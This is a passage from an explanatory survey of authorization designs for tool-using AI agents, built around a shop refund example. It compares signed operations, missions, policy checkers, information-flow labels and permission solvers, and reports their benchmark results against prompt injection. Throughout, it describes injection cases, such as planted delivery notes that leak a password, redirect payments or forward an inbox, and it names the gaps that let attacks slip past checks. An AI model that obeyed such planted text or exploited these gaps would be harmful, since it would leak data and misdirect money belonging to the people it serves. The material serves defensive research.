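Their alternative uses a broker, a component that holds the credentials and makes the calls, so that the agent never handles the credentials itself. A broker alone wouldn't be enough, because a manipulated agent could ask it for any call the credentials allow. Yu and colleagues therefore have the broker, which they call a custodian, act only on an operation that the user has signed. They write an operation as

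o = (act, bind, valid).

| Part | Contents | For the refund |
|---|---|---|
| act | The type of action, the credential to use and the exact limits | Use the payment key to refund £40 on order 1182 to the original card |
| bind | Who may carry out the operation, and who may receive a secret if one has to leave the broker | The shop's broker, with no recipient |
| valid | The expiry time and the number of uses | 30 minutes, one use |

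The refund would then take five steps:

1. The agent makes its normal refund call, with a reference in place of the payment key. The reference gives it no access.
2. The broker turns the call into o and sends it to the clerk's device with r, a random value that works only once.
3. The device displays o, and the clerk approves it with a passkey, a sign-in credential that the clerk might unlock with a fingerprint. The device signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins pieces of data together.
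4. The same use of the passkey produces a key that the broker needs to unlock the stored payment key.
5. The broker computes β again from the operation it has received and checks the signature. If they match, it makes the call and returns only the result to the agent.

If someone changed £40 to £400 after the clerk approved, H(o) would change and the signature check would fail. A thief who copied the broker's storage would get only encrypted data, because the broker can't unlock the payment key without the clerk's passkey.

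Because this approval can be used only once, it can't produce a second refund. But if the payment service's reply is lost, the broker can't retry with the same approval, so the clerk may have to sign again. The payment service still needs Vuppala's retry rule to recognize the duplicate. Yu and colleagues also allow approvals with unlimited uses until they expire, for low-risk work such as reading an inbox. Such an approval is close to a standing permission, although it has an expiry time and a signed record of who granted it.

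In Yu and colleagues' tests, a call through the broker took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The tests used software in place of a real passkey and left out the time a person takes to decide. That time would matter far more than the delay the broker adds, and the paper lists the burden of approvals in realistic work as an open question.

The refund shows why a workflow could need many approvals. The signed operation has to cover everything that affects the call, including a hash of the email's text. If the agent needs the customer's record to write the email, the clerk can't approve all three calls at the start. The clerk could sign the read first, and then the refund and email together, since Yu and colleagues allow one signature for a list of operations. A mission needs only one approval because the agent can write the email later without the clerk approving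 its text.

Yu and colleagues prove that their protocol has six of the seven security properties they define, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, keeping a credential secret in the broker's memory while the broker uses it, requires special hardware. The proofs also assume that the user's device displays the operation accurately and that the operation includes every field that matters. Their protocol does best in their comparison with ten other designs, including South and colleagues' delegation tokens, on criteria they chose themselves.

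### Calls inside the limits

McGuinness says that a mission controls the issuing of tokens but doesn't evaluate individual actions. A service can compare a call with the approved resource, action and limits, but the mission doesn't show whether the call serves the goal. While the mission is active, the agent can use its authority freely. He considers this sufficient for low-risk workflows with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens. Agents that take consequential actions on their own need another layer that checks each action as it happens, which he leaves to a separate specification. In his example, an accounting entry of up to $500 counts as consequential, so the £40 refund probably would too.

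The agent's plan carries no authority either, although the agent can decide how to divide up the task and which tools to use. If it tries to read other customers' records for comparison, the record system denies the request. This would block much of the excess data collection that Cao and colleagues observed, as long as the approval names individual records. However, McGuinness reports no tests with agents.

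The approval doesn't include the plan, so it doesn't fix the order of the calls. The agent could email the customer to say the money is on its way and then fail to issue the refund. Clark and Wilson's certified procedure would fix the order, and Thomas and Sandhu's steps could keep the email permission inactive until the refund was complete. A mission lacks that protection so that the agent can plan its own steps. The intent can list "the customer has received £40" as a sign of success, but under McGuinness's rules that text is only for display and audit.

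Prompt injection also remains possible within the limits. McGuinness says a mission reduces the private data an agent can reach but doesn't control how information moves between approved calls. Suppose the notes on the customer who placed order 1182 contain the password for the accounting system, as in the earlier example. The customer has also written a delivery note telling the agent to include all notes in its email. The agent reads the approved record and emails the approved address, so every service accepts its calls and the customer receives the password along with the £40.

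With Yu and colleagues' broker, the clerk could catch this if the device displayed the email's full text and the clerk read it. An automatic check would need data showing that part of the email came from the notes in the customer's record.

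## The view that each call should be judged by the task, the history and the source of its data

When the shop approved the refund, nobody knew that the customer's notes contained a password. Some researchers conclude that permission granted at the start can't be enough, because an agent learns what its job involves as it works. They want software outside the model to judge each call just before it runs, based on what the workflow has done and read so far.

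*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's to-do email says. The email tells the agent to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. Nobody could have known which tools the task would need without first reading the email. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Alice's instructions and the planted one both reach the agent as text in an email, and both require more access than the user's request mentioned. If the agent had been permitted only to search for Alice's email, it could not have finished the task, but general permission to use email would have let it forward the inbox.

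Zhou and Zhang limit a source's influence to what it has the authority to decide. Data that the agent finds may settle a choice the user's grant left open, but it may not widen the grant. A staff directory can supply the address of a recipient the user is allowed to write to. If a document contains an instruction to copy in somebody else, following it would be a new disclosure, which only a person or procedure with authority over that disclosure can approve. Limiting the source to a short answer doesn't solve the problem. When a workflow checks whether a draft may leave the company, a "yes" from the wrong source can still release confidential data.

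### Rights that shrink as code runs

The idea has a precedent in platforms such as Java, which run code from several origins inside one program. These platforms gave each piece of code fixed rights based on its origin and used stack inspection to prevent confused deputies. When code attempted a sensitive operation, the platform checked all the calls still in progress and allowed the operation only if every piece of code in them had the right to perform it. Untrusted code therefore couldn't delete a file by calling a trusted library.

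Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, pointed out that this check ignores code that has finished. In one of their examples, a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes the file with that name. The plug-in returns the name of the password file. Only trusted code is running when the program deletes the file, so the platform allows the deletion. Similarly, once the refund agent has read a customer's delivery note, the note may have determined the next call's arguments.

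Abadi and Fournet proposed to base a program's rights on everything that had run. If Cₖ is the set of current rights and S(x) the fixed rights of the next piece of code x, then

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∩ S(x).

Once the plug-in has run, the program loses the right to delete files, because the plug-in never had it. The program can get the right back only through an explicit step in its code. With a construct called "Accept", trusted code checks the result it received from less trusted code and takes responsibility for it. The trusted code can never recover more than its own fixed rights. The explicit step also gives auditors a place to look when something goes wrong.

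Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann note that this kind of control is safe but may stop code that is authorized to run. Abadi and Fournet expected that few calls in existing libraries would need an Accept, though they had not yet built their model into a full platform. Agents are a harder case because they read other people's text in most jobs, so the exceptions would become routine. For example, if the shop treated a customer's text as code with no right to issue refunds, the refund agent would lose that right as soon as it read the record. Newer systems try to avoid this by tracking less than the whole history.

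### Rules on tool names and arguments

Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a policy, a list of rules that each allow or forbid one tool under certain conditions on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error message, so the agent can try something else.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data. For the refund, it might allow reading one customer's record, refunding £40 on order 1182 to the original card, and sending email. After a tool returns a result, the model can propose a new policy. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent adopts the new policy P′ automatically if

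A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If the proposed policy, P′, allows any call that the current policy, P, does not, Progent treats the change as an expansion and sends it for approval. It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. If the model proposed to raise the refund limit from £40 to £400, the solver would find a refund of £41, for example, and Progent would hold the change back. A company can have a person review expansions, reject them all, accept them all, or set a rule for each tool.

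A planted instruction might therefore fool the model that writes the policy without giving the agent more power, as long as the approver refuses. But the comparison measures only how much a policy allows. Suppose the first policy lets the refund agent email any address because nobody has looked up the customer's yet. Once the agent has read the record, limiting email to the customer's address counts as a safe narrowing. So does limiting it to an address that an attacker wrote in the delivery note, because either limit allows only part of what the first policy did. The shop could avoid this by starting with no permission to send email, but someone or something would then have to approve the address each time.

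### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents outside text from changing the plan at all. According to *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a privileged model plans from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model processes untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks policies when the plan calls a tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the two-model pattern to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison.

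For the refund, the privileged model would write a short program that reads the record, extracts the address, refunds £40 and sends an email. It would never receive the delivery note, so the note couldn't add a step to the program, though it might still mislead the quarantined model about the address or the wording of the email. Each value also carries a record of its origin, so a policy can block an email whose text came from the staff notes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the interpreter's use of a restricted form of Python, some features of which make a plan hard to analyse in advance. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

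The separation suits the refund because its steps are known. Alice's to-do email is much harder, since the user wants the agent to take its next steps from text that the planner isn't supposed to read.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents Fides, which attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records, in the simplest case, whether it is public or secret. A result computed from several values is untrusted if any of them was untrusted, and secret if any was secret. The shop could then require a trusted value for the refund's card and forbid secret text in outgoing email. Zhou and Zhang give the usual names for exceptions to such rules. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification permits the release of restricted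 data.

If the planner read an untrusted value, its whole context would become untrusted. Fides can instead store the value in a variable and give the planner a reference to it. The refund agent's planner could then pass the customer's address to the mail tool without reading it, so an instruction planted in the address field would not reach any model.

### Tying authority to each argument

Li and colleagues focus mainly on attacks that use the approved tool but change one argument. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill to the recipient named in a particular file, and an attacker's message tells the agent to pay the same amount into another account. Banning all outside data would make the task impossible, because the agent has to read the correct recipient from a file. Instead, the system has to check whether the recipient came from the file the user meant.

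In ToolFence, a model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions turns the request into a set of narrow permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and where each argument must come from.

| Kind of argument | What the value must match | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | a value in the user's request or a trusted record | order 1182; £40 |
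| Derived | a named field that a named tool returned in this session | the card in the payment record; the address in the customer's contact details |
| Free | nothing, so the agent may choose it | the wording of the email |

An ordinary program, with no language model, then checks every call. A call that used a new card number from the delivery note would fail because the number came from the wrong field. A second £40 refund would fail because the permission allows only one use. The program reserves that use before it makes the call, and if the payment service's reply is lost, it keeps the reservation until someone finds out what happened. This prevents the repeated £40 refunds that McGuinness's missions would allow. However, the agent could still leak the accounting password in the email if the shop let it choose the wording freely.

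If the agent needs a permission that the first model left out, a separate model reviews the request and can grant it. Li and colleagues tested each part with Llama3.3-70B on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on ten kinds of agent. Removing the checks on arguments raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 5.1% to 24.0%. With a fixed list of permissions, to which the second model could add nothing, that share hardly changed, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

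Checking the source of a value can't help when the user supplies the wrong value. In a separate test of 285 unauthorized calls, ToolFence let through five, all from one task. The user's request in that task gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence allowed the calls because the number matched the request.

### A customer record, summarised and emailed

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses "permission laundering", its term for a leak in which one permitted call reads data and another sends it out.

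Their system gives every value a budget, which is the set of destinations and effects the value may still reach. Someone sets an initial budget for each source. Each tool has a pass-through budget, an upper limit on what anything it produces may reach. If tool t turns inputs x₁, …, xₖ into output y, then

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

The system allows a call only if its effect is in the budget of every value that contributed to its arguments. A value's budget can therefore shrink as the value passes through tools, but never grow.

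Suppose the refund agent uses a summarising tool before it writes to the customer. The shop might set these budgets:

| | Show to the clerk | Refund order 1182 | Email this customer | Email anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and order details | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Staff notes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pass-through of the summarising tool | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Write u, r, e and x for the four columns. A summary of the contact and order details alone has the budget

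{u, r, e, x} ∩ {u, r, e} = {u, r, e}.

The agent may send it to the customer but not to an outsider, even though the mail account accepts any address. If the staff notes also go into the summary, the budget is

{u, r, e, x} ∩ {u, r, e} ∩ {u, r} = {u, r}.

The system now blocks the email to the customer too, so the accounting password stays in the shop. The block works whatever the delivery note contains, because the rule doesn't depend on how the model interprets the text.

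A model's output doesn't show which parts of its context it used, so ChainCaps keeps one budget for the whole context and intersects it with the budget of everything the model reads. Once the notes are in the context, that budget is {u, r}, and the system would block even an email that said only "Your £40 is on its way". The shop could avoid this by providing a tool that reads the contact details without the notes. Or someone could issue a declassification token, a signed exception that works once and only for that email.

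Jiang and colleagues argue that a single label per value is too coarse for such policies. With m independent destinations, 2ᵐ combinations are possible, so the four columns would need 16 labels, whereas a budget needs four yes-or-no entries. This argument applies only to simple labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* uses labels that list who may read the data, which can express some of the same restrictions.

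### Each step checked against the steps before it

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea of shrinking rights to the whole task. Their system, Runtime Authorization Consistency checking (RAC), starts from a grant that covers actions, resources, purposes, delegation and conditions. In their example of a calendar assistant that went on to search email and message a colleague, one condition forbids contacting other people.

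Before each call, RAC makes four checks:

1. The service's ordinary access rules allow the call.
2. Each resource in the call comes from the grant or from the verified output of an earlier step.
3. The call continues an accepted step in the same session, unless it is the first.
4. The call is no more permissive than the authority left over from that earlier step.

If the call passes, RAC keeps only the remaining authority that the step allows later calls to use. The email search fails because reading a calendar leaves no authority to read email. RAC leaves blocked steps out of the history, so a later call can't use one as justification. It also ignores the agent's account of why it needs a call.

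In the test described earlier, RAC caught all of the unsafe workflows, while the best of the simpler checks let about half through. But Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same rules that RAC enforces, so this result mostly confirms that the program follows its specification. A second test is more informative because its 300 workflows were written by a language model that had no information about RAC. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 unsafe steps it reached (92.8%). The best simpler check caught 68.8% of those it reached, and neither blocked a step that it should have allowed. Zhang and colleagues left out the cases whose correct answer depended on ambiguous wording, which are probably the hardest. In a test with a real file server, RAC stopped nine unsafe calls before they reached the server. Without RAC, five of these calls had harmful effects.

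The prototype rejects any step that depends on the results of two earlier steps. If the refund agent's email needed both the address from the customer's record and the reference number from the payment service, RAC would block the email. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this stops legitimate work and say that such steps need a rule for merging two sets of remaining authority.

RAC also takes the grant as given and doesn't examine whether it was too broad, so it needs something like an approved operation to start from. McGuinness's missions also need a check like RAC on each call. The two approaches therefore complement each other more than their supporters' separate arguments suggest.

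### Attacks blocked and tasks completed

The other systems have results from live agents. Most were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, messaging or office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data its tools return. Researchers measure how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task. AgentLAB is a harder benchmark that spreads an attack over many steps.

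| System and test | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the system | Tasks completed with no attack, without → with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | maintained, without a large loss |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% → 3.9% | maintained, without a large loss |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
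| ToolFence, Agent Security Bench | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| ToolFence, AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |
| ChainCaps, its own 82 tasks | 25.2–67.8% → 0–4.8% | 100% → 96–100% |

The Progent tests used GPT-4o, the CaMeL and ToolFence figures are for Qwen3-max, and the ChainCaps ranges cover five models. The models and the mix of attacks differ, so the table doesn't show whether Progent or ToolFence is better. Fides also ran on AgentDojo, and its developers report that it completed a wide range of tasks securely with "a modest loss in utility".

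Progent's result tests its solver less than it appears to, because Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every policy expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing in the main experiment, and the low attack rate came from the policies that the language model wrote. The first policy, with no later updates, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. This is encouraging evidence that models can write useful rules, but the guarantee that an attacker can't widen the policy matters only when the approver sometimes refuses.

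The CaMeL figures come from Li and colleagues, who were promoting a rival and used the same model for planning and for reading untrusted data. The drop of 23 percentage points in completed tasks is large, and CaMeL also took 12.95 times as long as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.63 times for ToolFence. CaMeL's developers might have tuned it better, but some loss is to be expected because a plan written before the agent has read anything will suit some tasks badly.

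Three of the defences that Li and colleagues compared stopped every attack on AgentDojo, so that benchmark no longer separates the best ones. On AgentLAB, which does separate them, ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can scatter instructions across several records until a harmful step looks necessary for the job, and the reviewing model then grants too broad a permission.

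Jiang and colleagues built their 82 tasks (56 attacks and 26 legitimate jobs) around the leaks that ChainCaps is meant to stop. They counted an attack as successful only if data left its assigned budget, so the results depend on the budgets being right. They acknowledge that the baseline rates don't describe ordinary company traffic. In an additional test, attackers who adapted to the system failed in all 14 attempts. Speed isn't a reason to reject the check, which took a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call.

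### Who writes the rules

A common objection is that these systems only work if their rules are right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. It adds that an instruction planted in a tool's result might lead the update mechanism to relax the policy.

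Shi and colleagues address the first point by having a model write most of the rules, alongside fixed company-wide rules that it can't override. Progent's solver addresses the second if someone reviews policy expansions carefully. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so anyone who reviewed them would have little to read.

ChainCaps measures most clearly how much the rules matter. It requires someone to write a manifest for each tool, stating the budgets of the tool's data and the effects the tool can have.

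| Quality of the manifests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

These percentages all fit a test of only 11 attacks, or a small multiple of that, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the gap is very large. With naive manifests, the system let most attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate work. Jiang and colleagues conclude that writing manifests is the main obstacle to using ChainCaps. They offer a program that flags common errors, such as a destination with no limit. A checklist also seems to provide most of the benefit of an expert.

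The work also grows more slowly than with grants for each job, because the shop would write manifests for its record, payment and mail tools once and use them for every refund. Rules about a particular order still have to come from somewhere else, such as a model that reads the request, an approval, or permissions derived from the agent's plan.

### Labels that spread and labels that disappear

In 2003, Abadi and Fournet judged information-flow tracking "often too restrictive and impractical" for general-purpose platforms. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a similar problem for agents. When an agent's context grows too long, software may condense many earlier turns into one summary. If the summary takes the lowest trust label of any turn, a single untrusted item makes all of it untrusted. After a few hours of work, the agent might have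 no trusted data left and be unable to do anything that requires it.

ChainCaps has this problem in practice. It wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult legitimate tasks. Clearing the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%, which is still too many for a shop processing refunds. Shah and Kathrotia list several remedies: summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately, recording the source of each claim, replacing old results with placeholders, or keeping untrusted data in variables as Fides does. ToolFence avoids much of the spreading because it checks the source of particular arguments instead of labelling the whole context. Its task completion rate on AgentDojo fell by only two percentage points, but it doesn't check free arguments, such as the text of the email. A stricter system would catch the password but also block more harmless emails.

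Labels can also get lost when an agent stores what it has learned for later sessions, because its memory system may keep a claim but drop the limits on how to use it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The refund agent might remember that a customer prefers refunds on a new card but not that the preference came from an unverified delivery note. A month later, the agent could mistake the preference for shop policy. In that study, storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorized actions.

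### Effects that the check can't observe

All these systems depend on monitoring the calls that matter. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps involved effects it did not observe, such as a script that the agent wrote to a file for later execution, or data that passed between programs inside a command shell. A tool can also do more than its manifest lists. If the shop's refund tool also sent each customer's details to an outside accounting firm, the check would detect only a permitted refund.

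The researchers don't claim to solve this at the level of tool calls. Zhang and colleagues would route file, program and network access through the same checkpoint or restrict it on the computer itself. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the operating system inspect what a shell command does, or that a network monitor look for data leaving. These measures are sensible, but each adds a component that someone has to configure correctly. They are much easier to apply to an agent with three narrow tools than to one that can run any command.

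Some attacks need no forbidden call. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller. They also exclude attacks on the text an agent shows its user. Suppose a planted note leads the refund agent to tell the clerk that the card payment failed and that the customer needs a bank transfer. The agent has only written a message, and every check on its tools has passed. Clerks who believe the message may make the transfer themselves.

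## Whether the needed permissions can be known before the work starts

An approval for the refund on order 1182 can be precise because the clerk's request already gives the order, the amount and the card. Suppose the clerk instead writes, "The customer on order 1182 says something was missing. Refund what they're owed." The agent has to work out which item was missing before anyone can state an amount. It may need the packing list, the courier's records or an earlier complaint, and nobody knows yet which of these will identify the item.

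If an agent's authority comes from the approved operation, someone has to set the limits of that authority before the work starts. But as Zhou and Zhang point out, the agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after seeing intermediate results. Surapani and colleagues describe a related problem with everyday requests. "Triage these tickets" expresses a goal, but software can only check a list of operations, objects, recipients and time limits. They consider turning the goal into such a list an unsolved problem, whatever format the token has.

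A rule can supply some of the missing information. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". The task defines the amount completely, but no fixed limit fits it because nobody has looked up the balance yet. The shop's approval already works this way for the card, since "the original card" identifies exactly one card even if the clerk never sees its number. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes the same model, in which a concrete task authorizes only the operations it implies. This works for values that nobody knows yet, but not for unknown steps, since "refund what they're owed" doesn't specify which records the agent should read.

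### Working out permissions from a plan

Once an agent has a plan, software can calculate which permissions the plan needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do this for agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack. Each service offers a set of methods, such as reading or deleting an email, and each scope allows some of those methods. The system works in five steps:

1. It takes from each service's public documentation which scopes allow which methods.
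2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If O(s) is the set of methods that scope s allows, and O(s₁) ⊆ O(s₂), then s₁ goes below s₂.
3. The agent submits its plan, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in it.
4. The system asks the user for any scope the agent lacks. The user can allow it always, for this session or once, or refuse.
5. It checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credentials only to calls that pass.

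The hierarchy is based on what the scopes allow, because their names can mislead. In Outlook, "Mail.Read" is not a narrower version of "Mail.ReadWrite", despite its name.

For the third step, let xᵥ be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimizes

Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

on condition that, for every call in the plan, at least one selected scope allows it. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. If the agent already has some scopes, the solver keeps them and looks for the smallest addition.

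It might seem enough to pick the narrowest scope for each call, but that can grant too much. Suppose the shop's refund tool makes two requests to the payment service, one to look up the payment and one to refund it, and the service offers these scopes:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | look up a payment, list all payments | 2 |
| Refunds | issue a refund, cancel a refund | 2 |
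| Order desk | look up a payment, issue a refund, add a note | 3 |

Choosing the narrowest scope for each request gives the first two, with a total score of 4. The solver picks the third, which scores 3. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available by more than one route through its hierarchy. The score treats every method as equally serious, so a scope with one dangerous method looks better than a scope with five harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different measure.

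They tested the solver on about 2,600 requests written by a language model for ten real applications with 32 to 247 methods each. Some requests needed one method and others several, and 170 were written for groups of three applications. For comparison, they gave language models the same plans and documentation and had them choose a minimal set of permissions. The proprietary models succeeded in 70% to 83% of cases, and the open ones in 20% to 34%. When the proprietary models made errors, they mostly granted too much. They did worst on services with deep hierarchies and on plans that involved several applications.

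The comparison used the solver's answers as the standard, so it doesn't measure MiniScope's own accuracy. Those answers are minimal by construction, as long as the documentation is correct and the quantity the solver minimizes is sensible. The comparison does show that an exact calculation beats a language model at this job and is cheaper. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to an agent's running time. Using a model for requests across several applications added about 50,000 tokens, or $0.063, per request.

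Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. Six requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested permissions covering 12 methods when 5 would have been enough. These permissions let it change and delete events, although the interface described it as read-only. This finding doesn't depend on whether tasks can be predicted, because a connector's tools are fixed and anyone can list them.

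MiniScope has two limits that matter for the refund. First, it selects scopes, so the shop would still allow refunds in general, not just the one on order 1182. Second, Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within a granted scope.

The second limit is that the agent writes the plan and may rewrite it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent's first plan only reads mail, so the system requests read-only access. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent's new plan includes both sending and deleting. The system then asks for full access to Gmail, which the user can refuse. Even without the instruction to delete, the system would have needed to make a second request, because the first plan left out permission to send the reply. The system derived the right permissions for each plan, but nobody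 knew at the start what the whole job would need.

### Predicting permissions from the request

Another approach determines permissions from the user's request instead of a plan. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to list a company's search services but also requests permission to list its subscriptions. An ordinary authorization server grants both if the agent's rules allow them, because it has no information about the task. In the paper's design, a trusted proxy passes the user's original request to the server, which grants only the scopes that match it.

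El Helou and colleagues at Cisco compared two ways of matching requested tools to a task. In the first, a language model describes the ideal tool for the task, and software finds the real tool with the most similar description. The server grants the scope if the agent asked for that tool and the similarity is high enough. This method suits the refund badly because it considers one tool at a time and the refund needs three. In the second method, a language model directly assesses whether each requested tool is suitable for the task.

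To test them, the team built ASTRA, a dataset that pairs tasks with both suitable and unsuitable scopes. A cleaned version in *CAPMAS* (2026) has 7,722 tasks and 1,217 distinct tool endpoints. Matching showed clear limitations as tasks needed more scopes, which is a bad sign for multi-step workflows. El Helou and colleagues also warn that their approach may block an agent from something it needs, because the server grants only what the task seems to need.

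In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured both kinds of error in a related test. The dataset has 600 tasks at an invented company. Each task is labelled with the permissions it requires, chosen from a list of 15 that includes reading a database and emailing someone outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks, then tested both it and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 100.

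| | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied at least one permission they needed | 21% | 11% |

Before running the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. The share of tasks missing a needed permission had to be below 10%, and precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks required) had to average at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. A stricter setting reduced unnecessary grants but blocked more work.

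Imperfect predictions may still limit permissions much better than roles alone. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and compared the results with giving every agent all 15 permissions. Limiting agents to their department's role cut the risk-weighted total by 27.9%, and adding the trained model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. The 84.4% includes permissions the model removed by mistake, so part of the improvement comes from breaking legitimate tasks.

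These results come from one independent researcher and synthetic data. They still give some evidence that the permissions a task needs can be known in advance, because an independent expert who relabelled tasks agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. For clear requests under a written company policy, people could tell what a task required, but the models fell short. Real requests are often vaguer. The labels are also broad. For example, "send external email" doesn't specify an address, so even if the labels were predicted perfectly, the refund's targets would still have to come from the order.

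Training may help an agent that assigns work to other agents give them permissions closer to what the work needs. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), an agent had to judge whether satellite images and legal documents justified a boundary change. It delegated the work to agents acting as an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained model gave them narrower sets of tools and files than the untrained one did, and the task still succeeded. This was a single episode, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it does.

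### Fixing the plan before reading anything

The needed permissions are easier to know in advance if the agent writes its whole plan first. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends this plan-then-execute pattern for complex tasks. A planner turns the user's request into a list of steps before any tool has returned outside data. An executor then carries out the steps one at a time, with only the tools that the current step requires. CaMeL is a stricter design of the same kind because it also tracks the data.

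For the £40 refund, the executor could read the customer's record in the first step but could not issue refunds or send email until later steps. As with CaMeL, a planted instruction could not add a step, but it could still affect the content of a planned step. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that looks up a report on the web, summarizes it and emails the summary to a chief executive. If an attacker controls the website, the agent follows its plan exactly and emails the attacker's text to the executive.

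A person can also review a finished plan, and a solver like MiniScope's can calculate the scopes it needs. A fixed plan is rigid, though. In ReAct, the common alternative, the agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so it can adapt when something unexpected turns up. Del Rosario and colleagues accept that a fixed plan becomes a problem if it is wrong and the agent can't revise it, and they describe replanning loops. But if the agent revises its plan after reading tool results, outside text may have influenced the new plan, so the permissions need to be checked again.

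Early planning can even increase the authority an agent gets. If the request is to "refund what they're owed", a planner that hasn't seen the order would have to permit access to every record that might matter and a refund of any amount up to the order's total. An agent that looked at the packing list first might need much less authority.

### Open-ended work

McGuinness's missions are the most developed proposal in this debate for tying authority to the approved operation, but he doesn't claim that they suit every agent. "Mission shaping" is his term for turning what someone approved into limits that software can enforce. In *The Mission Shaping Problem*, he writes that many tasks are not fully knowable when someone first approves them. For tool-using agents whose path isn't known in advance, the sequel, *Mission Shaping Is Not Enough*, advises companies to "lead with containment" and to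 treat the mission more as a record for governance than as a guarantee of safety.

He contrasts two tasks. In the first, a chief financial officer asks an agent to assemble the papers for a board meeting, reconcile the final numbers and call back before releasing anything. The company knows which systems are involved, and the work has clear stages. In the second, an agent has to research vendors, summarize the options and "begin outreach where appropriate". It will read outside content at every step, and nobody can list in advance which permissions it will need.

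Containment means setting up the agent's environment so that a mistake or an attack can do only limited damage. For the vendor research, McGuinness suggests short-lived credentials, an isolated browser, and a person's approval before any message goes to an outsider. The company then needs to know beforehand which effects would be serious, which is usually easier than knowing which steps will be necessary. Containment also adds work, since every tool call has to pass through a checkpoint and somebody has to monitor it.

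The concession is narrower than it may sound. McGuinness calls the two layers equals, thinks most real deployments fall between his two examples, and would put missions first for structured financial work. The shop's ordinary refunds are the same kind of case as the board papers.

In *From Scopes To Intent*, a talk at a 2026 summit for developers who use the Model Context Protocol, Hingnikar and Aguiar said that inferring intent "IS NOT a solved problem". Both work on authorization at Okta, and their talk included a demonstration of intent-based authorization, so they had little reason to understate how well it works. Their slides then quote McGuinness's advice on containment. The talk therefore shows that some people building such systems share his view, but it adds no measurements and isn't an independent source for the concession that the problem is unsolved.

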